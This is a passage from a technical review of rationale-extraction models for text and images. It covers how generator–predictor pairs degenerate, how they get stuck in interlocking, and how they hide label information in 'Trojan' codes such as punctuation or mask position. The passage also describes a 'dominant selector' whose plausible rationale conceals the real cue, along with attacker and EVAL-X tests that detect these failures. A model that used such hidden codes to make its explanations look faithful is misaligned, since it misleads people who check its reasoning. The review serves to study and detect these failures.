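| Beer appearance, 10% of words kept: accuracy | 82.05 | 87.10 |
| Precision of the rationale | 86.14 | 68.37 |
| Beer appearance, 20% of words kept: accuracy | 83.88 | 87.50 |
| Recall of the rationale | 79.98 | 59.63 |
| Appearance sentences only: accuracy | 81.4 | 87.0 |
| Accuracy from the unselected words | 74.6 | 85.8 |
| Relation between two words: accuracy | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| Accuracy from the unselected words | 36.8 | 56.6 |

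In every task, the predictions improved while the rationales got worse. For the appearance sentences, a separate predictor given only the leftover words was right 85.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as one given all the words (87.1 per cent). Redundancy may explain some of that, since a reviewer can praise a beer twice in one sentence, but it doesn't explain why precision fell by almost 18 points when the generator learned the label. From one scathing review of a cloudy, yellow beer, this generator selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

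The evidence of degeneration in ordinary RNP is weaker. With tight limits on rationale length, RNP tended to select colour words from the appearance sentences. Most of these texts begin with the colour, so a generator could select some colours for positive reviews and the rest for negative ones. Accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent from the full text. The paper calls this only a clue. Reviewers may also prefer the look of some colours, in which case the model had found a correlation already in the dataset and not created a code.

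### Interlocking

A model can also get stuck on a selection that is far from optimal. Yu and colleagues, in their later paper on interlocking, illustrate this with a text of two sentences, the first of which is more informative about the label. Suppose the generator starts by always selecting the second sentence. The predictor learns to classify from that sentence and is not trained on the first. If the generator then selects the first sentence, the predictor performs badly, so training pushes the generator back to the second.

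They give invented payoffs for the possible combinations. Written as losses, where lower is better, they are:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But if both networks have settled on sentence 2, the loss is 2 and neither network can lower it alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. If only the generator changes, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor changes, it rises to 20.

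Yu and colleagues trace the trap to the shape of the loss. Let π be the generator's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it makes each selection, and let L*(π) be the loss after the predictor has adapted to that policy as well as it can:

L*(π) = min over θ_p of L(π, θ_p)

Their theorem states that L* is concave in π, so its graph never falls below a straight line between two of its points. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is an average of the losses on the different selections, weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in π. L* is the lowest of these lines at each π, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is concave.

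In the table's example, if the generator selects sentence 1 with probability p, the loss is p + 20(1 − p) for the predictor fitted to sentence 1 and 10p + 2(1 − p) for the one fitted to sentence 2. With only these two predictors available, L* rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. Gradient descent that starts near p = 0 therefore returns to p = 0, because the loss there increases with p. Concavity makes such traps possible, but not every poor selection is one, because a concave curve can also fall all the way from one end to the other.

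In their main test, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on only the first sentences of beer reviews for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and then trained RNP as a whole. This was a deliberately bad start, because the first sentence is usually about appearance. It contains the annotated rationale for aroma in only 0.5 per cent of test reviews, and for palate in 0.2 per cent.

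| Aspect | Epochs on first sentences | Accuracy (%) | Rationale F1 | First sentence selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 14.5 |
| Aroma | 15 | 80.4 | 49.3 | 31.2 |
| Aroma | 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5 |
| Palate | 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 63.9 |
| Palate | 15 | 77.1 | 1.3 | 83.1 |
| Palate | 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 |

With a normal start, RNP's F1 was 65.9 for aroma and 51.0 for palate. The experiment shows that a bad start can trap the model, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The paper gives only indirect evidence of that. In normal training for aroma and palate, RNP selected sentences about the overall impression in more than 20 per cent of reviews during the first seven epochs.

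A concave loss is probably not the only thing that can keep a model stuck on a meaningless selection. Soft attention, which gives every sentence some weight instead of selecting one, has a convex loss under certain assumptions, so in theory it should not get stuck. But in the hardest palate setting, a version that learned its selections through soft attention alone still chose the first sentence in 97.3 per cent of reviews, with an F1 of 2.2. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to keep learning.

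### How the two failures differ, and where they meet

Azzolin and colleagues call interlocking "orthogonal" to degeneration, because degenerate explanations can be optimal for prediction. Better optimization should help an interlocked model, but it could bring a degenerate one closer to encoding the label perfectly in its selections.

The palate result after 20 epochs shows that interlocking doesn't need a code. The generator selected the first sentence of every test review, so its choice couldn't reveal the label. The predictor's 75.6 per cent accuracy must have come from the sentences themselves, perhaps because beers that look good also tend to feel good in the mouth, which would be a dataset correlation. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added such a correlation by putting a comma or full stop before the first sentence, with the choice of mark agreeing with the label in 70 to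 80 per cent of reviews. At 75 per cent agreement, RNP again chose the first sentence of every palate review.

The feedback that causes interlocking could also build up a code. Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that degeneration can be traced to correlation added by the selector. If the generator happens to keep full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a positive sign. The generator then gets a lower loss for keeping full stops from even more positive reviews. They note that training may strengthen the original bias in this way.

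In the example of the 2,000 reviews, each step towards encoding the label brings a larger reward than the one before. Suppose that the generator starts by keeping full stops from 500 of the 1,000 reviews in each class and commas from the rest, and that the predictor adapts fully at each stage. Keeping full stops from 100 more positive reviews and 100 fewer negative ones adds only 0.03 bits of information about the label. The next four steps of the same size add 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.47 bits. This follows from the concave loss, which is highest when the punctuation is random and lowest when it encodes the label perfectly, in either direction. The slope is zero at the maximum, so some chance imbalance has to start the process.

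A generator that finds real evidence early may never degenerate in this way, because selecting that evidence also lowers the loss. The account by Liu, Niu and colleagues therefore explains how degeneration can develop on clean data, but does not imply that it must.

### Trojan explanations and the dominant selector

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. They describe three kinds. In the first, the mask alone encodes the label, as in a position code. In the second, the label is encoded by an arbitrary mapping from tokens to classes, as in the punctuation code. In the third, one class is the default, which the predictor outputs whenever it detects no sign of the others, as with the blank mask for positive reviews in the three-class code.

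To see whether such signals occur in trained models, they tried to predict each model's decisions from its masks alone. For RNP, the predictions were correct 69.1 per cent of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, and 41.4 per cent of the time on news articles in four categories, where chance is 25 per cent. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the result was barely above chance. They point out that success doesn't prove that the predictor uses the mask, because masks that select meaningful words could also differ between classes, for example if unhappy reviewers tend to leave their verdict until the end.

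A second test comes closer to measuring what selection adds. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the model's decision from counts of punctuation marks, other symbols, capital letters and tokens. For RNP on film reviews, accuracy was 51.2 per cent with counts from the full text and 57.8 per cent with counts from the selected text. Counts from the selected text were also more predictive on the news articles (46.8 against 41.4 per cent) and on electronics reviews (60.4 against 56.4 per cent). The increases are modest, and they too leave open whether the predictor relied on the counts.

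A rationale can look sensible and still mislead. In what Jacovi and Goldberg call the dominant selector, the generator in effect classifies the text from one passage, then gives the predictor a different passage that will lead it to the same answer. In their invented example, a model wrongly classifies this film review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", because people also write "not disappointed". But the generator has learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid citing a country as a reason. It therefore selects "disappointed", but only when "Iran" has already led it to classify the review as negative.

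When the selector picks "disappointed", the word is then as reliable a sign of a negative review as "Iran" would have been. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive, although neither word appears in the rationale. Anyone checking the model would assume that it had made an ordinary error about "disappointed". The link between "Iran" and negative reviews is a correlation in the dataset, but selection hides it and makes "disappointed" more predictive than it is in the full texts.

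Comparing rationales with human annotations wouldn't reveal this model's defect, since a person might well have marked the same word. Azzolin and colleagues built graph models with the same defect. They trained the models to highlight explanations very close to those people had defined as correct, then showed that the models also relied on attributes outside the highlighted part.

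## Can an attacker expose the patterns a predictor relies on?

Human annotations can't show what a predictor has learned, so Liu, Niu and colleagues test the predictor directly. They train a second generator, the attacker, to find tokens in each review that make the predictor give the wrong class. The idea came from an experiment in which a predictor became very accurate on selections that seemed to contain almost no sentiment.

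### High accuracy from arbitrary fragments

For this experiment, they removed the accuracy term from the generator's objective and left only the penalties on length and on switching between 0 and 1. The generator then kept about 10 per cent of each beer-aroma review, or around 14 tokens. They trained one predictor on these fragments and another on the full reviews.

The first predictor reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews, close to the second predictor's accuracy with the full text. But when given the fragments, the second predictor was right only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Liu, Niu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment, so the first predictor must have learned to treat trivial patterns as signs of the label.

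That predictor did poorly on the validation set, the reviews held back from training. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't state the accuracy in the text. The validation set is unbalanced, with 6,579 positive and 2,218 negative reviews for aroma, so a predictor that always answered "positive" would be right 74.8 per cent of the time. Any accuracy on this set should be compared with that baseline rather than with 50 per cent.

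A correlation added by the selector should carry over to new reviews of the same kind, so the weak validation result is hard to reconcile with one. This generator also had no way to learn to encode the label in its selections. In Liu, Niu and colleagues' causal account, the label influences the generator through the training update, but here the update depended only on the length and layout of the mask. The generator read the whole review, so its choices may have differed slightly between the classes by accident, but training would not have strengthened the difference.

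Memorisation is a simpler explanation. Aroma has 30,338 training reviews, and a fragment of 14 tokens will usually be unique to its review. A predictor only has to store one bit per fragment, and a recurrent network of the size used here has more than 100,000 weights. The generator may also have selected much the same words from each review throughout training, because the two penalties favour a single block at the beginning or end of the review, although the paper calls the selection random.

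The 58 per cent figure may understate how much sentiment the fragments contain, because the full-text predictor had learned from complete reviews and here received inputs that were nine-tenths blank. A fairer measure is the accuracy of a predictor trained on such fragments and tested on new reviews.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The closest experiment to a control comes from an overlapping team. In *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor for 300 epochs on a random 12.5 per cent of the tokens in each beer-appearance review, redrawn at every training step. They then froze the predictor and trained a generator against it for another 300 epochs. They report that the model "does not work at all".

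They attribute the failure to noise, since over 80 per cent of the tokens in these reviews lie outside the passages that people marked. But redrawing the selection also stops a predictor from memorising fragments, so the failure would also be expected if memorisation produced the 95 per cent in the other experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different shares of the text, and one drew scattered tokens at random while the other used a trained generator with a penalty on scattering.

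Three tests would work better. For each explanation, the table gives the accuracy that a predictor trained on the fragments would have if only that explanation applied.

| Test | The predictor memorised the reviews | The selection signals the label | The fragments contain real sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training labels and retrain the predictor: training accuracy | High | About 50% | About 50% |
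| Use new reviews, half of them positive | About 50% | High | High |
| Fix each mask in advance without reading the review, then retrain: training accuracy | High | About 50% | High |

None of these needs human annotations, and the first doesn't require a new generator because the original never used the labels. The explanations could also be true at the same time, in which case the results would fall in between.

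Memorisation may matter in ordinary training too. *Exploring Practical Gaps* tracked plain RNP on beer appearance, with about 20 per cent of tokens selected, and compared the masks before and after each training step. After about 100 epochs, each step changed the selection by only about two tokens per review. From then on, training accuracy kept rising but validation accuracy and overlap with human annotations did not, because the predictor was fitting chance patterns in an almost fixed set of selections.

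In joint training, a code could develop from the chance imbalance those accidents create. The random-selection experiment can't show whether this happens, because its generator received no feedback from the predictor. It does show that high training accuracy isn't evidence that a rationale is meaningful.

### What the attacker does

The attacker has the same structure as the generator. It reads the full review and outputs a mask, and the predictor classifies the tokens that the mask keeps. It can't insert or alter words, as most attacks on text classifiers do. With f_a for the attacker and θ_a for its parameters, its objective for two classes is

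minimise over θ_a: H_c(1 − Y, f_p(Z_A) | Z_A), where Z_A = f_a(X) is the attacker's selection

The label Y is 0 or 1, so the wrong class is 1 − Y, and the attacker's loss is lowest when the predictor confidently predicts that class. With more than two classes, the attacker targets a randomly chosen wrong class for each review.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the generator and predictor update on the generator's selection, as in plain RNP. Then both stay fixed while the attacker updates, using gradients that pass back through the predictor. The attacker's loss includes the penalty on length, which keeps its selections about as long as normal rationales. It omits the penalty on scattered tokens, because Liu, Niu and colleagues think that trivial patterns are often discontinuous.

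The 2,000 reviews from the earlier example show how this exposes a code. A predictor fitted to the generator's selections gives a full stop a 0.9 probability of being positive and a comma a 0.1 probability. Every review contains both symbols, so the attacker can run the code in reverse:

| Reviews | Attacker keeps | Predicted probability of positive | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 positive | "," | 0.1 | Negative (wrong) |
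| 1,000 negative | "." | 0.9 | Positive (wrong) |

The predictor classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 reviews correctly when it receives the generator's selections, but none when it receives the attacker's.

To attack a review it hasn't trained on, the attacker has to work out the true class from the text. If it mistakes a negative review for a positive one, it keeps the comma, and the predictor correctly predicts "negative". An attacker that recognises the class 90 per cent of the time would therefore succeed on only 90 per cent of these reviews. A low success rate can mean either that the predictor is sound or that the attacker is poor.

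The same attack works on codes that depend on position. If a predictor has learned that opening words mean "positive" and closing words mean "negative", the attacker can keep the opening words of a negative review, because every review has some. The attack should also work on the graph models described by Azzolin and colleagues, where every graph contains both the green and violet nodes that stand for the two classes.

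### Which patterns can an attacker flip?

Liu, Niu and colleagues support the method with two corollaries about conditional probability. The first concerns a pattern t that doesn't settle the class:

if 0 < P(Y=1 | Z=t) < 1, then for any p between 0 and 1 there is a generator g with P(Y=1 | Z=t, g) = p

A generator that keeps full stops from 100 positive and 900 negative reviews gives p = 0.1, and other splits give other values. Whatever link the original generator created between the full stop and the positive class, some attacker can create the opposite one. The corollary assumes that a generator can be any function, including one that recognises the class of each review perfectly.

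The second corollary is about a real positive rationale, r₊, that never occurs in a negative review:

if P(Y=0 | Z=r₊) = 0, then no attacker g_a can make P(Y=0 | Z=r₊, g_a) > 0

(The published version has Y=1 in the conclusion, which must be a slip because the condition already makes the positive class certain.) If the predictor relies on phrases that a negative review doesn't contain, the review can't be made to look positive by an attacker, who can only select text from the review.

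Both statements are correct, but the difference between them is whether a pattern occurs in both classes or only one, not whether it is trivial or real evidence. Suppose that "a lovely ruby colour" appears in 190 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. The phrase is real evidence about appearance, and it predicts the positive class correctly 95 per cent of the time. The first corollary still applies to it, because an attacker could select the phrase only in the 10 negative reviews and make it a perfect sign of the negative class.

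The two cases differ in how many reviews the attacker can flip. It can flip 10 of the 1,000 negative reviews with the phrase and all of them with the full stop. The attack success rate captures this difference, so it is more informative than the corollaries behind it. But the attacker can use a different phrase in each review, so many phrases that each work on only a few reviews can add up to a high rate.

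### Attack success on the beer reviews

Liu, Niu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the predictor outputs the class opposite to the true label when given the attacker's selection. To measure this for plain RNP, they trained an attacker alongside the model but left out the corrective loss that their full method adds, so the attacker did not affect the predictor's training.

They plot the success rate during training for beer appearance, aroma and palate, with rationales of about 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the text. They call the rates for plain RNP "remarkably high" but give no numbers, so readers can compare aspects or lengths only from the curves. The text gives a figure only for models with corrective training, whose rates stay around 50 per cent.

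All the text experiments used a single random seed. The authors argue that twelve combinations of dataset and rationale length make up for this, but those combinations concern rationale quality. The attack rates cover only the three beer aspects, not the hotel reviews or the graphs.

Liu, Niu and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a peer-reviewed venue, in July 2025. The reviewers' reports don't appear to be public. As of December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a replication of the random-selection experiment or the attack rates. *Exploring Practical Gaps* uses the corrective method as a baseline, but it compares rationale quality and doesn't repeat the attacks.

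### Other ways for an attack to succeed

A high attack success rate shows that an attacker can lead the predictor to the wrong class by selecting text from the same review. Liu, Niu and colleagues take this to mean that the predictor has learned trivial patterns. Such patterns may well be part of the explanation, but an attack can also succeed against a predictor that has learned none.

An attack can succeed even when the predictor uses real evidence about the right aspect, most obviously in reviews with mixed sentiment. For example, a drinker may admire a beer's colour but complain that the head vanished at once. If the overall verdict on appearance is positive, the attacker can select the complaint, and a predictor that classifies it correctly will output "negative", which counts as a successful attack.

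Comments about other aspects give the attacker more text to choose from. If a beer looks good but tastes bad, the attacker can select the criticism of the taste. A predictor that treats this criticism as evidence about appearance has a real fault, but the fault is confusion between aspects, which can occur without any code created by the generator. The cleaned beer data probably contain more of these reviews than usual, because Lei and colleagues kept the reviews whose ratings for different aspects disagreed most. This filtering makes the data suitable for studying correlations added by the selector, but it also makes the attacker's task easier.

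Liu, Niu and colleagues discuss mixed reviews mainly to argue that they won't spoil corrective training. They welcome attacks that use comments on the wrong aspect, since these can teach the predictor to ignore such comments. This is a reasonable defence of the remedy, but it doesn't support using the attack's success rate as a measure of trivial patterns.

An attacker can flip a prediction by selecting text with no sentiment, because a predictor with two classes has to choose one even when the text contains no evidence for either. Suppose a predictor responds only to real evidence and answers "positive" when it finds none, and 40 per cent of the reviews in each class contain some real evidence for the other class. With 1,000 reviews in each class, the attacker can flip all the negative ones by selecting neutral words, and 400 of the positive ones by selecting criticism. Its success rate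 is 70 per cent, although the predictor has learned no spurious pattern.

An attack can have a high success rate even if the words it selects only slightly change the predictor's output. If the predicted probability of "positive" for neutral text varies between 0.48 and 0.52 depending on the words, the attacker can choose words that put it on either side of 0.5, and nearly every attack will succeed. The success rate counts a probability of 0.52 the same as one of 0.99. The average probability that the predictor gives to the wrong class would distinguish a learned code from a near tie.

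The balance of classes also affects the attack's success rate. On balanced data, the attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time against a predictor that gives the same answer to everything, so 50 per cent is the benchmark for neutral selections. In the annotated appearance reviews, 923 are positive and 13 negative, so the rate would be 98.6 per cent for a predictor that always answered "negative" and 1.4 per cent for one that always answered "positive". Separate rates for positive and negative reviews would avoid this problem and show whether the predictor has a default class.

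The attacker can also create false evidence by leaving words out. From "not a pleasant smell" it can select "pleasant smell", which any competent reader would call positive. Because it is not penalized for selecting scattered tokens, it can skip a negation or join words from different sentences.

### Is the predictor simply fragile?

The predictor learns only from text that its generator has selected. The attacker's selections can look very different from that text, and there are more than 10³⁰ ways to keep 29 tokens out of 145. Neural networks often make confident mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, so a search over this many selections, guided by the predictor's gradients, may find errors that have little to do with any pattern the predictor learned from the generator's selections.

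*Exploring Practical Gaps* reports evidence of this kind of weakness in a test with no attacker. A trained RNP predictor was given the passages that human annotators had marked as the best evidence in hotel reviews. In some cases it was much less accurate on these passages than on the rationales chosen by its own generator. The paper attributes the gap to the predictor having fitted a narrow range of selections closely and the rest badly.

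They also used the largest gradient in the training set to estimate how sharply the predictor's output can change when its input changes slightly. For plain RNP on beer appearance, this estimate kept growing for much of training. They read the growth as a sign that the predictor was learning trivial patterns, which would fit the account by Liu, Niu and colleagues. But a predictor this sensitive to small input changes is easier to fool in general, whatever caused the sensitivity.

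The attack also tests only the predictor, using selections that the generator may never make. In the experiments of Liu, Niu and colleagues, plain RNP selected about 10 per cent of the tokens in the aroma reviews, and 81.3 per cent of the selected tokens fell within passages that people had marked, though nearly all of those reviews are positive. This suggests that a predictor can be easy to attack even when its generator mostly selects relevant words. *Exploring Practical Gaps* likewise reports that plain RNP finds relatively good rationales in most cases. The attack success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model's rationales are meaningless.

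### Making the attack more specific

The most useful missing comparison is with a predictor trained without a generator. One could train it on the passages that people marked, or on random parts of the reviews, and then attack it under the same length limit. If the attack succeeded as often as it does against RNP, mixed sentiment and general fragility would be enough to explain the result. If it succeeded much more often against RNP, the difference would roughly indicate what joint training adds.

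A second improvement is to restrict the attacker to punctuation marks and other tokens that are equally common in both classes of full reviews. The attacker then can't select a complaint about the head or a criticism of the taste. A high success rate could still come from near ties on neutral text, so the predictor's confidence also matters. If a predictor gave lone full stops a probability of 0.9 for "positive" and lone commas a probability of 0.1, mixed sentiment or indecision could not explain the difference.

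The next step would be to check whether the generator uses the pattern. The attacker supplies a list of candidate tokens, and anyone with the trained model can count how often each one appears in each class, in the full texts and in the generator's selections, to see whether selection added a correlation. Liu, Niu and colleagues illustrate the attack with the full stop but do not report these counts for the models they trained.

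## Can a separately trained predictor detect the problem?

The attacker tests a predictor on selections that its generator may never make. EVAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, instead keeps the generator's actual selections and replaces the predictor with another model, called the evaluator. The evaluator plays no part in the original training, so it can't learn what the generator's choices signal. If the original predictor classifies the selections accurately and the evaluator doesn't, the original predictor may have been relying on a code.

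### Training on random masks

The evaluator has to classify incomplete inputs, so it trains on incomplete inputs. At each training step, the equivalent of a coin toss decides for every token whether to keep it or blank it out. With M′ for this random mask, f_e for the evaluator and θ_e for its parameters, the objective is

maximise over θ_e: E[ log f_e(Y | M′ ⊙ X) ], where each m′ᵢ is 1 with probability 0.5

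Apart from the sign, this is the cross-entropy that an ordinary predictor minimises, but here the mask comes from coin tosses. The tosses don't depend on the review, so the pattern of blanks contains no information about the label.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible evaluator outputs the true probabilities P(Y | X_S) for any selection, where S is the set of positions that the mask keeps. All 2ˡ masks are equally likely, so the objective is an average over them. Each mask's term is highest when the evaluator outputs P(Y | X_S) for that mask, so an evaluator flexible enough to do this for every mask maximises the whole average.

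To test a trained model, one first trains the evaluator on the same labelled data. The generator then selects text from the test set, and both the original predictor and the evaluator classify these selections. The test compares their accuracies and needs no human annotations.

In the 2,000-review example, the original predictor is right 90 per cent of the time when given a lone full stop or comma. An ideal evaluator would give each class a probability of 0.5, because both symbols occur in every review, and its accuracy should be no better than guessing. But near ties make accuracy unreliable, as they do the attack success rate. An evaluator that gives full stops a 0.501 probability of being positive and commas a 0.499 probability would also be right 90 per cent of the time, and if the two numbers were swapped, it would be right 10 per cent of the time. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because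 it would be about one bit per review for the evaluator in both cases, compared with 0.47 bits for the original predictor.

### Results on digits and chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues tested three jointly trained methods. L2X selects a fixed number of features. INVASE penalises each feature it keeps, so the number can vary between inputs. BASE-X, their own baseline, uses the same kind of penalty but estimates gradients differently.

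The first image dataset was MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The second had 5,600 chest X-rays, 2,776 showing an enlarged heart and the rest normal. Of these X-rays, 5,000 were for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, and the generator selected "super-pixels", blocks that it had to keep or drop whole.

| Data and method | Limit on selection | Accuracy of original predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
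|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, full image | none | 97.8 | – |
| Digits, L2X | 1 pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| Digits, INVASE | penalty weight 10 | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| Digits, BASE-X | penalty weight 10 | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| X-rays, full image | none | 78.0 | – |
| X-rays, L2X | 10 super-pixels | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| X-rays, INVASE | penalty weight 2.5 | at least 73.0 | 52.3 |
| X-rays, BASE-X | penalty weight 2.5 | 74.3 | 51.7 |

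The clearest result is L2X's on the digits, where the evaluator scored 11.4 per cent. A classifier that always answered "1" would score the same, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show a 1. The values of the selected pixels were therefore almost useless to the evaluator, while the original predictor could identify nearly every digit. With INVASE and BASE-X, accuracy fell by about 43 and 36 points, but the evaluator still did far better than chance, so their selections contained some real evidence. BASE-X marked some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting only a few pixels or none.

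On the X-rays, all three methods fell almost to the level of guessing. The test had only 300 images, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.9 points, which is too large to rank the three. Two radiologists, however, ranked the methods by whether the parts selected from 50 X-rays were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X, the paper's own alternative to joint training, ranked best. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4, BASE-X had an average rank of 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

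The way they set the limits probably made codes more likely. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5 per cent of the full-image model's. They tried L2X with limits from 1 to 200 pixels, and one pixel, about 0.13 per cent of the image, was enough. A text generator that keeps 10 or 20 per cent of a review has much more room for real evidence, so we can't predict its score from these results.

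EVAL-X was also less sensitive to missing control flow features, the ones that determine which other features matter. On the first of the three artificial datasets described earlier, L2X left out the control flow feature about three quarters of the time, but its accuracy rose from 67.1 to 68.4 per cent under EVAL-X. INVASE left it out less often, and its accuracy fell from 71.3 to 66.8 per cent.

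### Using a classifier trained on complete inputs

A test that takes less computation passes the selections to an ordinary classifier trained on complete inputs. *Learning to Explain* used this test for L2X, and Liu and colleagues used it on arbitrary fragments of beer reviews. A low score may mean that the evidence is missing, but it may also be due to distribution shift, since the selections differ greatly from the classifier's training inputs.

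Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, with the average colour. A network trained on the original photographs classified only 0.5 per cent of the degraded ones correctly, compared with 76.68 per cent of the originals. But a new network trained on photographs degraded in the same way classified 63.53 per cent of them correctly. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input, not the lost pixels.

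They also tried artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. When they removed the uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy soon fell, even though all 4 informative ones remained. A retrained model's accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features. A classifier trained on full texts could likewise do badly on a rationale that contains everything relevant, so a low score on this test is weak evidence of a code.

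### Retraining on the selections

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the features that an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and treats a sharp fall in accuracy as evidence for the explanation. For a rationale, the natural test is the reverse, keeping the selected features and removing the rest. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) recommend this version for evaluating explanations of finished classifiers. One reason is that features that count against the predicted class rank low, so ROAR leaves them in and the new network can use them to recover the answer.

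Keeping the selections is exactly what fails when a generator has developed a code. The new predictor trains on the same selections as the original did, and it learns the same rule. Jethani and colleagues make this objection to ROAR. Applied to the 2,000 reviews, the tests would give these results:

| Predictor given the selected symbols | What it trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The generator's selections | 90% |
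| Full-text classifier | Complete reviews | Unpredictable |
| Retrained predictor | The generator's selections | 90% |
| Ideal EVAL-X evaluator | Random parts of reviews | No better than guessing |

Another weakness of retraining is that a network can do well on many poor selections. On ImageNet, a network reached 63.53 per cent accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels. Accuracy after retraining should therefore be compared with the accuracy from random selections of the same size.

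### Class information in the shape of the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how a mask can distort a retraining test. In the notation used here, they split the information in a masked input as follows:

I(Y;Z) = I(Y;Z|M) + I(Y;M) − I(Y;M|Z)

The first term on the right is the information about the label that the visible values add once the mask is known. The second is the information about the label in the mask alone, and the third is what the mask would still add once the masked input is known. If the blanks are recognisable, the masked input reveals the mask completely, so the third term is zero and all the information about the label in the mask counts towards the score.

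To measure the second term, they trained a network on masks alone, with no pixel values. The masks came from standard methods for explaining an already trained classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict a text model's decisions from its masks, which is the closest equivalent for rationales, and got much weaker results. Photographs are a special case because a mask can trace the outline of a ship or a horse. A mask can also reveal the label without a code. Rong and colleagues give the example of a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or right of the picture, so any good explanation would reveal the answer through its position. High accuracy from masks therefore shows that a retraining test is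 open to distortion, but not that a code exists.

A mask-only test can also miss a code completely. With a perfect position code, the mask provides the full bit of information about the label. But if the generator uses the punctuation code, and full stops and commas occur in the same range of positions in both classes, the mask provides no information about it, and the formula assigns all 0.53 bits to the visible values. EVAL-X can detect both codes in principle, because neither position nor punctuation predicts the label under random masks.

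Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD, makes the mask hard to detect by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with ROAD's filling. Words can't be averaged in this way, so the method doesn't carry over directly to text.

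### What a low score can mean

EVAL-X depends on an evaluator that can handle any selection. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, as Ellinson and colleagues point out about REAL-X, whose predictor trains on the same kind of random masks. Jethani and colleagues checked their evaluator on the artificial data, where 11 features give only 2,048 subsets, by training a separate model for each subset. They compared AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and found that the evaluator's scores were slightly too low throughout. The shortfall was 0.001 to 0.027 for the three joint methods.

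They conclude that the order of the methods stayed the same, but it changed in one case. On the first dataset, L2X scored just above INVASE with EVAL-X (0.742 against 0.740) but below it with the separate models (0.759 against 0.767). Small differences between EVAL-X scores therefore mean little, even with 11 features. A beer review has too many subsets to repeat the check for each one.

EVAL-X was meant to avoid distribution shift, but the problem returns when rationales are very short, because its random training masks almost never keep so little of the input. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each token, a mask keeps an average of 72 or 73 tokens out of 145, with a standard deviation of about 6. A rationale at 10 per cent usually has 14 tokens, and fewer than one random mask in 10²⁴ would keep 14 or fewer. For an image of 784 pixels, a mask that keeps a single pixel is so unlikely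 that none would appear in training.

*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) lists REAL-X as filling dropped pixels with zeros. If EVAL-X did the same, an image with one pixel left would be almost entirely black, and "1" would be a natural guess because it usually has the least ink. The 11.4 per cent for L2X may therefore reflect the evaluator's reaction to a nearly empty image, so the size of the drop is weaker evidence about the code than it appears. L2X would still be at fault, because a single pixel chosen without knowledge of the digit could hardly identify one of ten digits 96 per cent of the time.

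The layout of a rationale can matter as much as its length. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90 per cent of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained a network. Its accuracy was 61.95 per cent when they removed scattered pixels at random and 5.33 per cent when they removed one random rectangle, although neither method took account of where the bird was. Generators that select rationales from text have a penalty that favours unbroken phrases, whereas choosing words by coin toss leaves them scattered.

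One possible improvement would be to train the evaluator by giving each review a mask that the generator had made for another review, chosen at random from those of about the same length. The masks would have realistic sizes and layouts but no link to the content of the review they cover. Reporting the evaluator's accuracy on the passages that people marked would also help. If it did well on those and badly on the generator's selections of the same length, a poor evaluator would be a less likely explanation for the low accuracy. The MNIST experiment has a rough control of this kind, since the same evaluator scored 86.7 per cent on the pixels that REAL-X selected.

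### Tests on text

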